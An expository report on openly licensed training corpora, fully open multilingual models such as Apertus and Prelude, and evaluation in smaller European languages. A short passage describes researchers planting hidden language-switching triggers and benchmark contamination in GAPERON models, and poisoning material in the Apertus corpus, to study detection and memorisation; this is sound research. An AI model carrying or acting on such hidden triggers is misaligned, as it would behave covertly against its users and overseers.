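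To compare corpora, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. The team's openly licensed mixture beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test. The web collection FineWeb was best on most tests. The team's mixture did better than FineWeb on two tests of school and academic knowledge, but clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense. The team suspects this is due to a lack of relevant text, since personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport are common on the web but rare in the Common Pile.

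They then trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The first was trained on a trillion tokens and outperformed older models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half the tests. It was particularly good at programming. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and performed about as well as Llama 2, although the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

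Comma's results are good evidence that openly licensed English can support a competent model. They are weaker evidence that the restriction does not hurt performance, because the models Comma matched were from 2023 and early 2024 and their developers had used different recipes. The team also tested Qwen3 8B, a later model of about the same size, which did better on most tests. Its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison mixes the effect of unlicensed text with that of 18 or 36 times as much training. In practice, training on that much text requires unlicensed material, because nobody has 36 trillion tokens of openly licensed text.

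### Nine corpora under one recipe

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) made the fairest comparison of English corpora in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. At each of four model sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion weights, they used the same model design, tokenizer and settings to train on nine corpora. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest models on 11 tests, after 300 billion tokens of training.

| Corpus | Licensing | Average |
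|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | Mixed or unspecified | 0.64 |
| DCLM | Mixed or unspecified | 0.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mixed or unspecified | 0.57 |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly permissive | 0.56 |
| HPLT 2.0, English part | Mixed or unspecified | 0.56 |
| SlimPajama | Mixed or unspecified | 0.55 |
| The Pile | Mixed or unspecified | 0.54 |
| Comma's training mixture | Openly licensed | 0.50 |
| Common Corpus, English part | Openly licensed | 0.47 |

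The team correctly concludes that licensing status alone does not predict performance, but the two corpora built in the conventional way from openly licensed, human-written text came last, below every mixed corpus at every size. The conclusion rests on the one exception, MixtureVitae, and on the wide spread among the mixed corpora. The best mixed corpus beat the worst by 0.10, while the worst beat Comma's mixture by only 0.04, so how a developer filters web text can evidently matter more than whether it is openly licensed.

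*MixtureVitae* is less strict than the Common Pile. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) combine openly licensed text with material they consider legally low-risk, such as government websites that carry no explicit licence. Their 211 billion tokens also include a large share of exercises in mathematics, programming and reasoning, many of them written by language models. They accept model-generated text if the model that wrote it has a permissive licence. But a permissive licence on a model's weights does not guarantee that its developer had permission to use the training text. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out because of this doubt.

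The exercises probably explain MixtureVitae's high rank. It comes close to FineWeb-Edu's average almost entirely because of two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where this kind of material seems to help. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu averages 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. Leaving out only CommonsenseQA drops MixtureVitae from fourth place to seventh. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that it overtook FineWeb-Edu, on a slightly different set of tests. It seems fairer to call the two close on average and good at different things.

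### Danish Dynaword and perplexity

The Danish experiment compares two openly licensed corpora, so it does not measure the effect of copyrighted text. It is useful because the team separated the effect of more text from the effect of different text. Enevoldsen and colleagues used the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. They trained it on the older Danish Gigaword, which has about a billion tokens, then on a sample of Danish Dynaword of the same size, and then on the whole of Dynaword. They did this twice, once starting from Google's weights and once from scratch.

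The main measure in these experiments was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token of a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and 1 means perfect prediction.

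| Test text | Gemma, unchanged | Continued: Gigaword | Continued: Dynaword, same size | Continued: all of Dynaword | Scratch: Gigaword | Scratch: Dynaword, same size | Scratch: all of Dynaword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 33.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 128 | 86.2 | 79.4 |
| Dialect | 62.8 | 54.1 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 219 | 144 | 128 |
| Mixed sentences | 16.0 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 48.8 | 43.0 | 39.2 |
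| Regional news | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| National news, 2025 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The first row uses works by the Danish novelist Johannes V. Jensen. The unchanged Gemma was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among about 34 equally likely candidates. Training it on Gigaword reduced this number to 29, training on the same amount of Dynaword reduced it to 27, and training on all of Dynaword reduced it to 25. Models trained from scratch did worse, at 128 with Gigaword and 79 with all of Dynaword. A few billion tokens of Danish can thus improve an existing model but are too few to train a comparable one from scratch.

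Averaged over the six texts, the sample of Dynaword beat Gigaword by 2.6% in continued pretraining and by 18% in training from scratch. The whole Dynaword corpus beat Gigaword by 5.9% and 26%. In training from scratch, more than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the different text and the rest from more of it, which presumably also meant longer training.

Different training text is not necessarily better, however. Four of the test texts come from Dynaword's sources. The team kept them out of training, but Dynaword contains similar material, including many old novels, which may explain why the results for fiction improved so much. The two texts from 2025 are more independent. In continued pretraining, the same-size sample was slightly worse than Gigaword on one of them and slightly better on the other.

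The Norwegian teams compared loss in Mímir's control runs. Loss is normally the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a difference of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 5% in perplexity. The machines differed by less than that, but 5% is nearly as large as the average gain from training Gemma on all of Dynaword instead of Gigaword.

Lower perplexity does not guarantee better answers. On the Danish part of EuroEval, the full Dynaword model beat the Gigaword model on seven of nine scores, mostly by less than the margin of error. It was worse than the unchanged Gemma at reading comprehension, summarising and questions from Danish citizenship tests. On a common-sense test with four options per question, every version scored about 25%, the same as guessing. A model this small cannot do some of the tasks at all, so those tasks can't be used to tell which corpus is better.

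### Licence, volume, quality and domain

The same text has the same effect in training under any licence. A licence can affect a model's performance only by determining which text a developer may use, and therefore how much there is, how well it is written and edited, and what it is about. None of the experiments varied only the legal status of the text.

| Experiment | Language tested | What differed between the corpora |
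|---|---|---|
| de la Rosa and colleagues | Norwegian | Publishers' text, total size, amount of web text and code |
| Borggren and colleagues | Swedish | Share of news, code, English and general Swedish |
| Fan and colleagues | English only | Opt-outs, 8% of the volume, amount of news and medicine |
| Kandpal and colleagues | English only | Licences, sources, filtering |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | English only in the main comparison | Licences, sources, filtering, share of exercises |
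| Enevoldsen and colleagues | Danish | Sources and size; both corpora openly licensed |

The domain of the training text, meaning its subject and genre, has the most consistent effect. Newspapers improved Norwegian punctuation, blocked medical sites improved answers about medicine, and the lack of hobby blogs hurt performance on common sense. Openly licensed collections are lopsided because governments, courts and scholars publish freely, while journalists and novelists usually don't. Nearly half of Danish Dynaword is legal text, and just over 1% is news. A Danish model trained on it might handle a benefits decision well and a football report badly, and an average score across many tests would hide the difference.

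Quality matters a good deal when there is plenty of text to choose from, as the differences among the English web corpora show. Volume matters most for a model trained from scratch and much less for one already trained on a lot of text. The disadvantage of using only openly licensed text therefore comes mostly from having less text, of fewer kinds. Although a ministry can't make a copyrighted novel free to share, it can reduce this disadvantage by paying people to write or release the kinds of text that are missing.

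### Smaller languages and larger models

The encouraging results from English do not transfer well to training from scratch in a smaller language. Comma's developers aimed to repeat no source more than six times in a trillion tokens. Reaching a trillion tokens with the 4.8 billion in Danish Dynaword would mean repeating the whole corpus about 200 times. German has much more open text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp et al., 2025) collected 154 billion openly licensed tokens, which would need between six and seven repetitions. For Danish, Norwegian or Basque, a model trained only on open text would have to learn mostly from English and other large languages.

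Nezhurina and colleagues gave their best English model a test of general knowledge translated into other languages. In several of them, it did better than a EuroLLM model of about the same size that had four times as much training. They can't say whether the knowledge carried over from English, the translated tests were unusually easy for the model, or text in other languages had slipped through the filter. They treat the result as a reason to inspect the corpus, which outsiders can also examine. The test measured knowledge rather than writing ability, which for a smaller language probably depends more on text in that language.

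Most developers for smaller languages start from an existing model, so the Mistral result in Mímir is the most relevant to them. It suggests that they can leave out publishers' text with little loss in performance, as long as they keep their web text and disregard what the base model was trained on. But the result comes from one base model, which had already learned from an unknown amount of Norwegian. A base model has probably seen much less Faroese or Northern Sámi, and a newspaper archive might matter far more for those languages. None of these studies includes a comparable experiment for a language of that size.

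The models in these comparisons are all small by current standards, with at most 8 billion weights and mostly fewer than 2 billion. Results at one size may not hold at another. MixtureVitae ranked eighth among the nine corpora at the smallest size but fourth at the largest. Fan and colleagues warn that their models may have been too small to absorb much of the blocked text. Larger models memorise more, so removing a publisher's archive might reduce their performance more, or it might matter less if they had learned the same facts from other sources. In the second case, the Norwegian results would understate how well a large model could perform when trained on open text.

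## Fully open models: what outsiders can repeat, trace and use

Two recent European projects, Prelude and Apertus, set out to cover many languages and have published nearly everything needed for the kind of search that the Norwegian team could not do in Mistral's training data. Prelude comes from a consortium co-funded by the European Union, and Apertus comes from Swiss public research institutions.

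### What a full release contains

The EU consortium OpenEuroLLM released its first official model in 2026. According to *Prelude 9B*, the release includes the weights, checkpoints saved during training, the training data, code and settings, the logs and the evaluation results, all under a permissive licence. The model has about nine billion weights, and the consortium trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens.

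The checkpoints let researchers study how the model learned. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude* reports one every 2,400 training steps of about 8.39 million tokens each, which is one every 20 billion tokens, or about 500 over the whole run. A Finnish linguist could run the same grammar test on each checkpoint to find out when the model's Finnish stopped improving.

When OpenEuroLLM announced the model, it was still packaging the data for annealing, the last phase of pretraining. At first, outsiders could therefore search most of the corpus, but not the text the model had seen last. During annealing, developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, usually on text they have chosen for its quality. A version tuned to follow instructions was also still to come, and it will add its own datasets.

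OpenEuroLLM publishes a token count for each language. None of the 14 fully open entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for disclosing these counts. Each smaller language gets little of the training data, because 80% is English, mathematics and code. The remaining 20% is about two trillion tokens, or just under 60 billion per language if the consortium had divided it equally. HPLT 3.0, one of Prelude's main sources, has 52 billion tokens of Norwegian and 3.2 billion of Basque. If the model trained on all of that Basque text once, the text would make up 0.03% of the training data, or one token for every 2,500 of English, mathematics and code. Basque's actual share could be higher, because the consortium also used PDF documents and machine-translated text.

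OpenEuroLLM's two descriptions of the data mix differ slightly. The announcement gives the number of languages as 35 and includes mathematics and code in the 80%, while the project page gives 36 and describes the 80% as English. Anyone can check these descriptions against the data catalogue, whereas with a closed corpus a reader would have to guess which was right.

Another advantage of public sources is that the findings from inspecting one collection apply to every model trained on it. Readers of Czech marked about a quarter of the Czech documents they sampled from HPLT 3.0 as unnatural. Unless the consortium filtered those documents out, Prelude was trained on them too. Czech users can inspect the collection themselves.

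### How Apertus handled its data

Apertus is the older and better documented project. ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the first version in September 2025, in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text that anyone can download.

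The team applied opt-outs retroactively by checking which sites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removing those sites' pages from older crawls. Publishers could thus keep out pages crawled years before they opted out. This does not remove copies on other sites, as Fan and colleagues found with the New York Times, and owners who opt out after January 2025 can affect only future versions.

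How strict an opt-out rule is depends on how the developer treats sites whose wishes are unknown. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice for the second version of the model, which also learned from images. For a large collection of illustrated web pages, the team chose to remove only the sites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2% of the collection. Keeping only the sites whose crawling rules appear in the team's database would have discarded about 96%. Some image collections no longer record which page a picture came from, so the team could not apply opt-outs to them and documented that instead.

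The software also removed personal data and toxic text. To keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word, the team used the Goldfish loss. In ordinary training, the model is trained to predict every token of a passage, and after enough repetitions it can memorize the whole passage. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model still receives them as context but isn't trained to predict them. The preceding words determine which tokens are left out, so the same ones are left out each time the passage appears. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it tends to go wrong at one of those tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

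For version 1.5, the team excluded collections with non-commercial, research-only or share-alike terms. The corpus is still not openly licensed in the strict sense, because most of it, as in Dolma, is web text whose writers never gave permission. It is better described as open access data from which the team has removed material from known objectors. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their measures are legally sufficient.

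The claim of "over 1,800 languages" also needs care. The corpus contains text labelled as 1,811 languages, all from FineWeb2, where many of the smallest have little besides the Bible and Wikipedia. The instruction data covered 149 languages. The report on version 1.5 gives a more modest figure of over 1,000 languages for the same corpus, and acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the model's quality in most of the smaller languages.

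### Gains in Romansh, losses elsewhere

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, after pretraining both models further on text, images and audio, with about four trillion more tokens for the smaller model and two trillion for the larger. The team also tried to fix a weakness in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has five regional varieties and a common written standard. The first version could translate into Romansh but tended to mix up the varieties.

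To remedy this, the team used a machine translation system to translate existing Romansh text into German, then trained the model to translate the German back into the original Romansh. Any machine translation errors were therefore in the German input, not in the Romansh the model learned to produce. The team used 5,000 examples for each of the six varieties.

It measured the effect with a test set from *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025), which was built with human translators. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short character sequences a translation shares with the human one. Both Apertus models have 8 billion weights. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, has 31 billion.

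| Translation | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Rumantsch Grischun (the standard) | 56.0 | 65.7 | 49.3 |
| German to Sursilvan | 51.4 | 62.2 | 45.5 |
| German to Surmiran | 46.2 | 62.1 | 40.6 |
| German to Vallader | 47.7 | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| German to Puter | 44.9 | 54.9 | 41.6 |
| German to Sutsilvan | 42.6 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| English to Danish | 64.1 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
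| English to Filipino | 60.2 | 47.5 | 64.6 |
| English to Swahili (Tanzania) | 53.2 | 47.5 | 61.8 |
| English to Serbian (Cyrillic) | 54.9 | 8.2 | 59.3 |

Bilingual readers who did not know which model had produced each translation also preferred the new version. They rated its translations into Sursilvan 77.1 out of 100 on average, against 51.8 for the old one. Scores hardly changed for two Swiss German dialects that had no comparable new training data, so the new data probably caused the gain in Romansh.

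The evidence is not independent, however. The team recruited the readers from its own members and their professional contacts, and Vamvas, who led the work on the test set, also contributed to Apertus. The human comparison also left out Gemma and every leading commercial model. The team has published the ratings, so another group of Romansh speakers could repeat the comparison.

Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh, credits Apertus's improved Romansh translation to its cooperation with the University of Zurich, according to persoenlich.com's *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026). The university had developed a translation system called Alas for the organisation, and the Apertus team drew on that research and training material. Anyone could have tuned an open-weight model such as Gemma in the same way, so the improvement does not show that full openness produces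 better Romansh. But the team has published its 30,000 examples, so other developers can use them to support Romansh.

The last rows of the table show that Filipino, Swahili, Tamil, Kannada and Urdu got worse. The collapse in Serbian looks like the result of a change of alphabet, since a good translation in Latin letters would share almost no characters with a Cyrillic one. Less multilingual text may explain some of the other losses. About 40% of the first version's corpus was not in English, whereas the two main multilingual sources supplied under 30% of the text in the early stages of version 1.5 and 18% in the last. Nobody has tested that explanation, but outsiders can propose it because the team published the data mixture.

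### Tracing an answer to training text

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 introduced in 2025 for its OLMo models, lets users search a model's training data for the wording of its answers. For example, if an OLMo model tells a resident that an appeal must reach the municipality within four weeks, the resident can check whether that wording appears in the training data.

1. It looks for every run of words in the answer that also appears, word for word, somewhere in the training data. This includes the data for tuning. It keeps the longest version of each run and does not let one extend across the end of a sentence.
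2. It discards most of these runs and keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long or contain rare words. "In the case of" goes, while a phrase naming a particular statute probably stays.
3. For each remaining run, it fetches up to ten training documents that contain it.
4. It merges overlapping runs and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and the whole answer, and highlights the matching words for the user.

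Ai2 has built an index that lets software look up any phrase in a corpus of trillions of tokens within seconds, without reading it all.

A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, and the user can open the document and see who wrote it. That is often enough to settle a question about provenance. But a match does not prove that the model got its answer from that document, because the same fact may have been on many other pages in different words, and the model may have relied on those. A match also does not prove that the answer is true, since the document could be wrong or out of date.

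The absence of a match means even less, because the tool cannot find a page that gives the same information in other words. This limitation probably matters more in smaller languages. Finnish nouns take many different endings, so two sentences about the same thing are less likely to share a long run of words than in English. A model answering in Danish may also be using something it learned from an English page, in which case there is no Danish text to find.

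Even developers who have the whole training corpus cannot always find the cause of a fault. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company created it, mostly in languages with little text. The first version did not do this. Xu and colleagues checked their tuning data and found nothing that named another developer as the model's creator. They suspect the cause is text written by other models, either on the web or among the worked solutions in the tuning data. Some of those solutions came from Kimi, Qwen and Gemma, and research they cite suggests that a model can pick up another model's traits from its output even after someone has removed every explicit sign of them. The case also exposes a gap in the idea of a fully open model, because every example is public but some were written by models from companies that keep their own training text secret.

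### Research that needs control of the corpus

To measure how a certain kind of text affects a model, researchers have to choose what goes into its training data, because searching a corpus only shows what it already contains. Godey and colleagues did this in GAPERON by planting language-switching triggers and by training some versions on benchmark test sets.

Someone studying a finished model from outside could not have run either experiment. If a model scores unusually well on a test, an outsider can suspect contamination but has no otherwise similar, uncontaminated model to compare it with. Godey and colleagues had both the contaminated model and the clean one. Their release also gives other researchers a set of models with known faults. A team with a new method for detecting hidden triggers can test it on GAPERON, because the triggers in those models are public. On an ordinary model,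 finding nothing could mean that there was no trigger or that the method had missed it.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also put test material into the first Apertus corpus for research on memorisation and data poisoning, and published the material as separate datasets. This let them say that a passage had appeared exactly 128 times.

Keeping test items out of training data also depends on access to the text. Xu and colleagues compared their tuning data with 595 benchmarks and found that the real matches were mostly in multilingual datasets containing translated test questions. In one of these, PangeaInstruct, the software flagged 9,114 examples, and a check of 100 suggested that about 71% were genuine matches. A developer who searches only for the English wording would miss these, which is a serious risk for a language whose few benchmarks are translations from English.

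### Who has repeated a training run

Both projects publish nearly everything an outsider would need to repeat their training, but nobody outside the two teams seems to have repeated either run.

The Apertus team partly repeated the training of OLMo 2 in what it calls a "short replication", at two sizes, with 1 and 7 billion weights. The team wanted to test whether its own model design and training method were more efficient, and in its experiments they were, by 30–40%. This shows that a well-equipped group could use Ai2's recipe, but not that following the recipe to the end produces the weights Ai2 published.

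The most thorough repetition involved much smaller models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained the five smallest Pythia models, with up to 410 million weights, nine more times each, changing only the random choices at the start. Training mostly followed the same course each time, although a few runs went wrong. This is good evidence that repeating a fully open recipe gives similar results, but it was not an outside check because some of Pythia's original developers took part.

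The first Llama was never fully open, but Meta listed its data sources, and other developers used the list to assemble a similar corpus called RedPajama. Geng and Liu (2023) trained *OpenLLaMA* on it and reported results comparable to Llama's on most tests. This supports the Open Source Initiative's argument that a careful description of the data is enough to build an equivalent model. But similar test scores can't show whether Meta's corpus contained anything Meta had not mentioned.

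The main obstacle for larger models is the amount of computing they need. The table uses Xu and colleagues' figures for Apertus. For the first version they report only the energy used, which equals about nine million processor-hours if each processor draws 560 watts, as they assume. The last column is for a hypothetical university with 64 such processors running without interruption.

| Training run | Processor-hours | Time on 64 processors |
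|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, smaller model, first stage | 45,000 | 1 month |
| Apertus 1.5, smaller model, three main stages | 225,000 | 5 months |
| Apertus 1.5, larger model, three main stages | 1.5 million | 2.7 years |
| Apertus 1.0, pretraining | about 9 million | 16 years |

These figures leave out tuning, failed runs and the staff who keep the machines running. The log for the second of the larger model's three main stages has 65 separate segments, because the job kept stopping for faults or for other users of the supercomputer. Anyone repeating the training would have different interruptions on different hardware. Rounding differences would then add up, as described earlier, so at best they would get a model that behaves in much the same way.

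A spot check would be much cheaper. An outsider could load one checkpoint, train on the listed data until the next one and compare the results. For Prelude, one interval is a five-hundredth of the run. However, the run will not continue as it did originally without the optimizer state, the training software's record of its recent adjustments. Because this record takes up about 90% of a full checkpoint, the Apertus team deleted it from intermediate checkpoints to save space and kept it only at the boundaries between phases. The start of version 1.5 does not require a saved optimizer state, because the team began there with a fresh one. A university could start from the published weights of the first version, repeat the first stage in about a month and compare its model with the team's. This would test whether the published recipe is the real one, and no one appears to have tried it.

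### Who uses Apertus, and for what

A year after its launch, Apertus had passed four million downloads. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 adapted versions. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly.

Users chose Apertus for different reasons, not all of which depend on its training data. AI Singapore built a version of its Southeast Asian model SEA-LION on Apertus because, for research, "you need to know exactly what data was used". The canton of Ticino is introducing a translation tool based on Apertus because its offices handle confidential documents in many languages. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* stresses that both the documents and the technology stay under the canton's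 control. Any good open-weight model on the canton's own servers would provide that control. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that it uses the model because it is good, particularly at translating between the national languages.

Soon after Apertus launched, some users called it "unusable". Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried it in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* reports that both Apertus and the model it was compared with usually gave acceptable answers, but Liip measured this on live traffic with changing questions and does not present the results as scientific. By September 2026, Liip judged version 1.5 clearly better but still behind commercial models in keeping to its sources, and had not used Apertus for any client. The search software contributed to one wrong answer about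 Zurich's population by picking an outdated page.

Openness has not given Apertus a lead, even on questions about Switzerland. On a test the Apertus team itself developed, the smaller Apertus model scored 64.6%, while Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, scored 67.9%. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that the first version of Apertus reproduced biases already known from commercial systems. A public corpus makes it easier to look for the source of a bias but does not remove the bias.

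Publishing everything doesn't guarantee a clear explanation. AIAL, an Irish research group on AI accountability, scored the summary of training content that the Swiss team wrote using the EU's template. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the whole document 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gives its general information section only 48 for clarity.

Since September 2026, Proton has offered Apertus 1.5 as an option in Lumo, the assistant that came last in the European openness index, and users can choose to send feedback to the researchers, as Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports. This gives the project information from ordinary users, which closed developers have always had about their own models.

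### Whether openness makes people trust a model more

No survey or experiment seems to have isolated how openness affects the public's trust in a language model. Large surveys cover AI in general. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), for example, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. That figure cannot show whether people would trust a model more if its training text were public.

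Asking Swiss people whether they trust Apertus more than ChatGPT would not show whether openness increases trust either. Apertus is also Swiss, publicly funded and non-commercial, and any of these could explain a preference. A better experiment would show everyone the same answers from the same assistant and tell a randomly chosen half that outsiders can inspect the text it learned from. Some participants should also hear that an independent body has inspected the text in confidence, since this is the main alternative to publication. The wording would need testing first, because people who hear that a chatbot is "open" may think it is free of charge, or that strangers can read their conversations.

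## Open evaluation in smaller languages

Most people who choose a model for Danish or Icelandic will look at its test scores, but few will search its training text. Publishing the material behind those scores is the easiest kind of openness, but it only helps if someone who reads the language examines the tests, and for smaller languages that has often not happened.

### What a score depends on

An outsider needs six things to check a score, and each has caused problems in practice: the test items, the prompts, the number of worked examples in each prompt, the scoring code, the exact version of the model and its raw answers.

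Benchmark questions can be nonsense. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) found an Icelandic science test question that consists of the word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The wording of prompts can also affect scores. In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) asked models to find short answers in a text. Replacing "Answer" with "Answer in max 3 words" improved the results drastically, because many models had been starting their answers with phrases like "The answer is".

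Testers often put a few worked examples before each test question, and the choice of examples can make scores hard to compare. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) reports that the examples for a science test in 20 languages mixed easy and hard questions, whereas the English examples matched the difficulty of the question being asked.

Faulty scoring code can mark good answers as failures. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had models play word games in 30 languages. Almost no model finished in a few combinations of game and language, and the team blames the software that reads the answers. The model version also matters, because models with similar names can perform differently in just one language. Nielsen and colleagues tested eight languages, and GPT-4 Turbo did significantly better than GPT-4 only in Icelandic.

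Raw answers can show why a model scored low. *NorEval* (2025), a Norwegian benchmark, examined 100 answers from instruction-tuned models that had done badly at idioms, grammar correction and translation. The model had switched to another language, often English, Swedish or Danish, in 23% of the answers, and had added unnecessary text, such as an offer of more help, in 26%. It had understood the task but got the answer wrong in only 13%, and 9% of the answers were correct. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models knew almost no Norwegian.

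### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose testers give two models a 200-question grammar test, the size of one of the Icelandic tests, and try three wordings of the prompt.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Model B | 74% | 76% | 75% | 76% | 75% |

Model A scores higher on its best wording, but model B scores higher on average across wordings, so a developer who publishes only one of these measures can choose which model appears better without reporting anything false.

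Even with the first wording, A's lead is uncertain. If A alone answered 30 of the 200 questions correctly and B alone answered 22, the difference is (30 − 22)/200, or 4 percentage points. Its standard error is √(30 + 22 − 8²/200)/200, or about 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 3.6, which runs from −3 to +11, so B could be the better model. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 2 to 6, and A's lead would be fairly certain. But the interval accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test, not for the choice of prompt or for questions that make no sense.

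*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests models that grade other models' answers. On some of its measures for Norwegian, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 ranks higher depends on which of three prompts the testers used.

### EuroEval and NorEval

EuroEval is the main public ranking for many of Europe's smaller languages. It began as *ScandEval* (2023), which covered Danish, Swedish, Norwegian, Icelandic and Faroese. Nielsen and colleagues later added German, Dutch and English, and by late 2025 the ranking covered 18 languages. The 2024 version tested four kinds of task: finding names in a text, judging whether an opinion is positive or negative, telling correct sentences from corrupted ones, and answering questions about a passage. The Icelandic ranking now also covers general knowledge, common sense and summarising.

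EuroEval runs each test ten times. Each time, it picks new worked examples at random and draws a new test set from the original, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation between runs.

The 2024 paper combines the tasks into a "rank score". The best model on each dataset gets 1. If the next model down is significantly worse, its score rises by the gap between them divided by the standard deviation of all the models' results. Otherwise, the two models tie. The final score is the average over the datasets, so a model with 1.24 is typically about a quarter of a standard deviation behind the best. In the 2024 Danish ranking, two versions of GPT-4 had 1.24 and 1.25.

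Outsiders can repeat these evaluations. In *A Benchmark for language models on European Portuguese*, the contributor duarteocarmo describes adding data for that language to EuroEval and gives a one-line command that anyone can use to test a model of their choice. EuroEval also stores its results publicly.

NorEval covers one language, Norwegian, in more depth. It has 24 human-made datasets, five of them new, in nine categories that include idioms, commas, summarising and truthfulness. Eight of the datasets are in Nynorsk, the less common written form, which 10–15% of Norwegians use. Norwegian law requires at least a quarter of written public information to be in Nynorsk, so a model that can only write Bokmål is of limited use to a ministry. On common-sense questions, pretrained models scored 41 to 61 in Bokmål and 33 to 52 in Nynorsk.

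The team wrote more than 100 prompts and, as in the Mímir experiment, counted each model's best result. It then ranked the models by their average score, adjusted for what guessing would achieve, and by Borda's count, which ignores the size of a lead. With 19 models, the best on a task gets 18 points, the next 17, and the last none. The two methods agreed on the top two pretrained models but not on the third. Mistral-Nemo-12B came third on average because it was the best of the pretrained models at reading comprehension. But it was second-worst at Norwegian idioms, commas and grammar, and Borda's count ranked Viking-13B third instead. The better choice between them depends on whether the buyer needs a model to read Norwegian or to write it.

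NorEval's main ranking has no confidence intervals. It compares models with human volunteers on 50 questions per test, so one answer changes the human score by two points. One model beat the volunteers by 1.2 points at judging comma use, and the team rightly warns against calling this human-level ability.

For Dutch, *Fietje* (2024) came with its test code and settings, and its developer ran every test five times to get confidence intervals. Repeated runs on the same questions show how consistent a model is, but not how much its score depends on which questions were chosen.

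### Closed models are ahead

In the broadest recent comparison, from August 2026, Hakimov and colleagues had nine models play 14 word games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain related words, and another copy of the same model has to guess it. Software checks whether the players follow the rules and reach the goal. A model's score, out of 100, is the share of games it finishes multiplied by how well it does in them.

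| Language | GPT-5.4 (closed) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Best open-weight model | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion weights (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 68.2 (Nemotron-3-Ultra) | 21.4 |
| Danish | 89.9 | 83.0 | 68.5 (GLM-5.2) | 11.3 |
| Dutch | 90.7 | 83.5 | 66.8 (GLM-5.2) | 15.0 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 (GLM-5.2) | 6.9 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 64.3 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 2.3 |

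Both closed models beat all the others in every official EU language. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model overall, did about as well in Danish and Dutch as in English but scored 25 points lower in Irish, compared with a seven-point drop for GPT-5.4.

The low scores for Apertus are weak evidence about the effects of full openness. It is by far the smallest of the seven open models, and it did badly in English too, so its main difficulty was probably with the games. The team left out EuroLLM and other EU-funded models for lack of time and money. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports scores of 86.7 for an earlier version of that model and 84.5 for the smaller Apertus on a test of translation from English into Norwegian, so the choice of fully open model also matters.

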